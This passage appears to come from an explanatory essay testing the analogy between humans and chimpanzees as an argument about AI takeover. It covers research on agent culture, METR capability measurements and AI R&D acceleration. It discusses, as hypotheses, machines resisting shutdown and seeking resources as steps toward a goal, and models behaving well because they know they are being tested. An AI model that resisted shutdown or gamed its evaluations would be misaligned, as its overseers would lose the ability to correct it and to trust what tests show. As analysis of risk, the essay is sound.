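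If, for illustration, the probabilities in order were 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their product would be about 0.3. Someone who finds every step likely should therefore think the whole chain will probably fail. A 30 per cent chance of losing control of the future would still deserve a great deal of attention. Ngo also cautions against applying that reasoning to probabilities far below 1 per cent.

Ngo's version barely needs chimpanzees. The comparison with animals mainly supports the fourth premise, that greater intelligence would bring control.

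### Which abilities count

AI Impacts notes that calculators outperform everyone at arithmetic without dominating anyone. The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell replies that "smarter than a chimpanzee" would then be meaningless too, even though humans dominate chimpanzees.

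Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence. Nobody can say whether dolphins or chimpanzees rank second to people, yet people control the fate of both. Ngo avoids this problem by asking whether machines will surpass people "at the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". Those tasks include research, planning, persuasion and organising others, none of which a calculator does.

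### Whether machines have knowledge and cooperation

The second step of the argument is weak if it relies on intelligence alone. Human dominance is a single case, and cleverer animals don't reliably prevail over less clever ones. If people owe their power largely to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, a brilliant machine with neither would lack most of that power, as would a chimpanzee born with a human mind.

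But large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, learn from far more human writing than anyone could read. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that the same program would have achieved much in 1950, without the internet to learn from. This reliance on human writing supports the cultural explanation of human power, and it also means that machines have acquired much of what human culture produced without repeating its history. They miss whatever nobody wrote down, including much skilled manual work.

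Machines can also copy skills more easily than people can. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, while a computer can duplicate a finished program in minutes. In Henrich's model of how skills survive, exact copying has no shortfall and no variation, so a skill lasts in a population of any size but never improves. To build up knowledge of their own, machines have to learn something new and pass it on.

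Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this by having AI agents, models that act step by step towards a goal, play 56 small text games with hidden rules. A model used to check the games reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of attempts without help and 95.8 per cent with a 300-character note from the designer. In one condition, a single agent played a game eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. The layout changed every time, so only general rules were useful to pass on.

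All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight attempts, the chain did only as well as the single agent did after about four. Changing agents did no harm in itself, because a chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the records of all earlier attempts, notes of the same 300-character length recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the stronger models, on the games where the loss was largest.

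Most of the lost rules take several attempts to notice, much as the harm from badly prepared manioc takes years to appear. Unlike a manioc cook, a machine can give its successor a complete record of what it saw. But long tasks produce more records than a model can take in at once, so developers often rely on running summaries, the arrangement that did worst. People did better in the 2021 experiment that Liu adapted, though the games were different. Chains of eight players passing messages learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts.

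Populations of AI agents give mixed results too. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated world built institutions and added to each other's work when scarcity, limited minds and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. As with animals, neither larger numbers nor greater intelligence alone produced cumulative culture.

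Being able to talk doesn't guarantee cooperation. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents could give something up to help one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Those models are old, but newer ones also have trouble in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent, partly because each agent leaves problems for the others to deal with. This makes a team less effective and harder for people to supervise.

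### What current systems can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, and its latest results show some abilities still improving exponentially. Models are weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

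Everyday work is also harder for AI models than the tests are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google.

Even so, machines already speed up the research that produces better machines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, a leading AI company, were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic withheld most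 of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

### Whether machines would compete

Chimpanzees and people descend from animals that fought for food, mates and territory, but machines do not. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of machines seizing power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that machines won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

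Russell answers that such aims arise anyway, as steps towards whatever goal people set. A machine can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable machine has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to seek money, computing power and influence, because they help with most tasks.

This answer is partly right, but Russell overstates it when he says that any objective will have this effect. A program that translates a letter has no use for a power station, and resisting being switched off would take more effort than the task justifies. The answer is much stronger for a machine that pursues a large goal for years with little supervision. Ngo's second premise is that such machines will exist, and it is the premise he trusts least. He also points out that humans did not succeed through intelligence alone, since they also had a "relentless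 drive to survive and thrive". He admits that his reasoning about machines' goals may rely too much on imagining them as people.

Competition doesn't require a drive to dominate, though, since farmers displaced chimpanzees without meaning them any harm. Machines don't eat, so their niche overlaps with ours less than a chimpanzee's does, but they need electricity, minerals and land for data centres. At present they use these resources on behalf of the people who pay for them, so the competition is between people. Machines would compete with people only if they began to acquire resources for goals of their own.

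### Designing the newcomer

Chimpanzees had no say in what humans became, whereas people choose what machines learn from, test them before release and can withdraw a model that behaves badly. This difference is probably the most important flaw in the comparison with chimpanzees. Carlsmith raises it when he compares AI to the arrival of aliens and remarks that "we get to build the aliens in question".

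Russell argues that people can't state everything they care about. He gives the example of social media programs that were given the objective of getting more clicks and learned to change users' preferences to do so. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had set, yet not understand that it was causing them problems. Russell thinks the program might understand this perfectly well. If its goal leaves out something people value, it has no reason to treat the loss of that thing as a problem.

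Dog breeding is a closer precedent than human evolution. People have shaped the minds of dogs for thousands of years and made them far safer companions than wolves, though not harmless. But dogs are much less intelligent than their breeders and can't work out what a breeder is selecting for, whereas a capable machine might behave well because it knows that someone is testing it. Carlsmith expects machines to seem human-like because of their training, and warns that they may also have incentives to appear more human than they are. People can design machines, an advantage that chimpanzees lacked over humans, but this advantage depends on being able to tell whether the design has worked.

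### Whether there could be a second jump

One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people can't happen again, because "you either accumulate culture (knowledge) or you don't". People already accumulate it, so on this view a machine could only do so faster. The post's author finds this fairly persuasive but leaves open whether a second divide could occur.

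The evidence from animals doesn't support such a sharp division. Chimpanzees seem to have combined simple tools into more complex ones, so they accumulate a little knowledge, and they differ from people partly in how fast and how much they do so. Human societies also differ enormously in power, from hunters with spears to farmers with rifles, even though all of them accumulate knowledge and their members have the same kind of brain.

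Another commenter asks readers to imagine being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. To the sleeper, the world would seem to move about 30 times as fast, and a century of change would pass in just over three years of waking life. The sleeper would soon be unable to follow events, let alone control them. Machines that think quickly, never retire and share what they learn could put people in the same position without crossing any new threshold.

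However, thinking faster doesn't speed up everything. A new variety of maize still has to grow, and a drug still has to take effect in a patient. METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold, far less than thirtyfold, and people are still doing part of the work. A twofold speed-up would matter more if it led to further speed-ups, but studies of apes can't help predict whether it will.

### What the harmlessness of chimpanzees shows

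The fact that chimpanzees don't threaten humanity as a whole is evidence about minds less capable than ours, and specifically about a species that is also rare, slow to breed and poor at building up knowledge. It doesn't show that every less capable rival is safe. Rats and bacteria have survived people's efforts to wipe them out by multiplying, and software can multiply faster than either. In July 2001, Code Red, a computer worm with no intelligence, copied itself onto more than 350,000 machines in under 14 hours.

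Clever animals' failure to threaten human dominance is no evidence that minds *more* capable than ours would be harmless. The argument that machines won't overthrow us because chimpanzees never did puts machines in the chimpanzees' position, when machines more capable than us would be in ours. Russell mocks a similar argument, that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. Both arguments rely on the record of things that people could easily control.

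The comparison also does not show that more capable minds would be hostile. We can learn about such minds from apes only by treating people as the newcomers and looking at how they have behaved. People have hunted chimpanzees for meat and cleared their forest, but they have also made it illegal to kill them. This is evidence from only one species, whose motives evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, whereas a machine's motives would come from its training.
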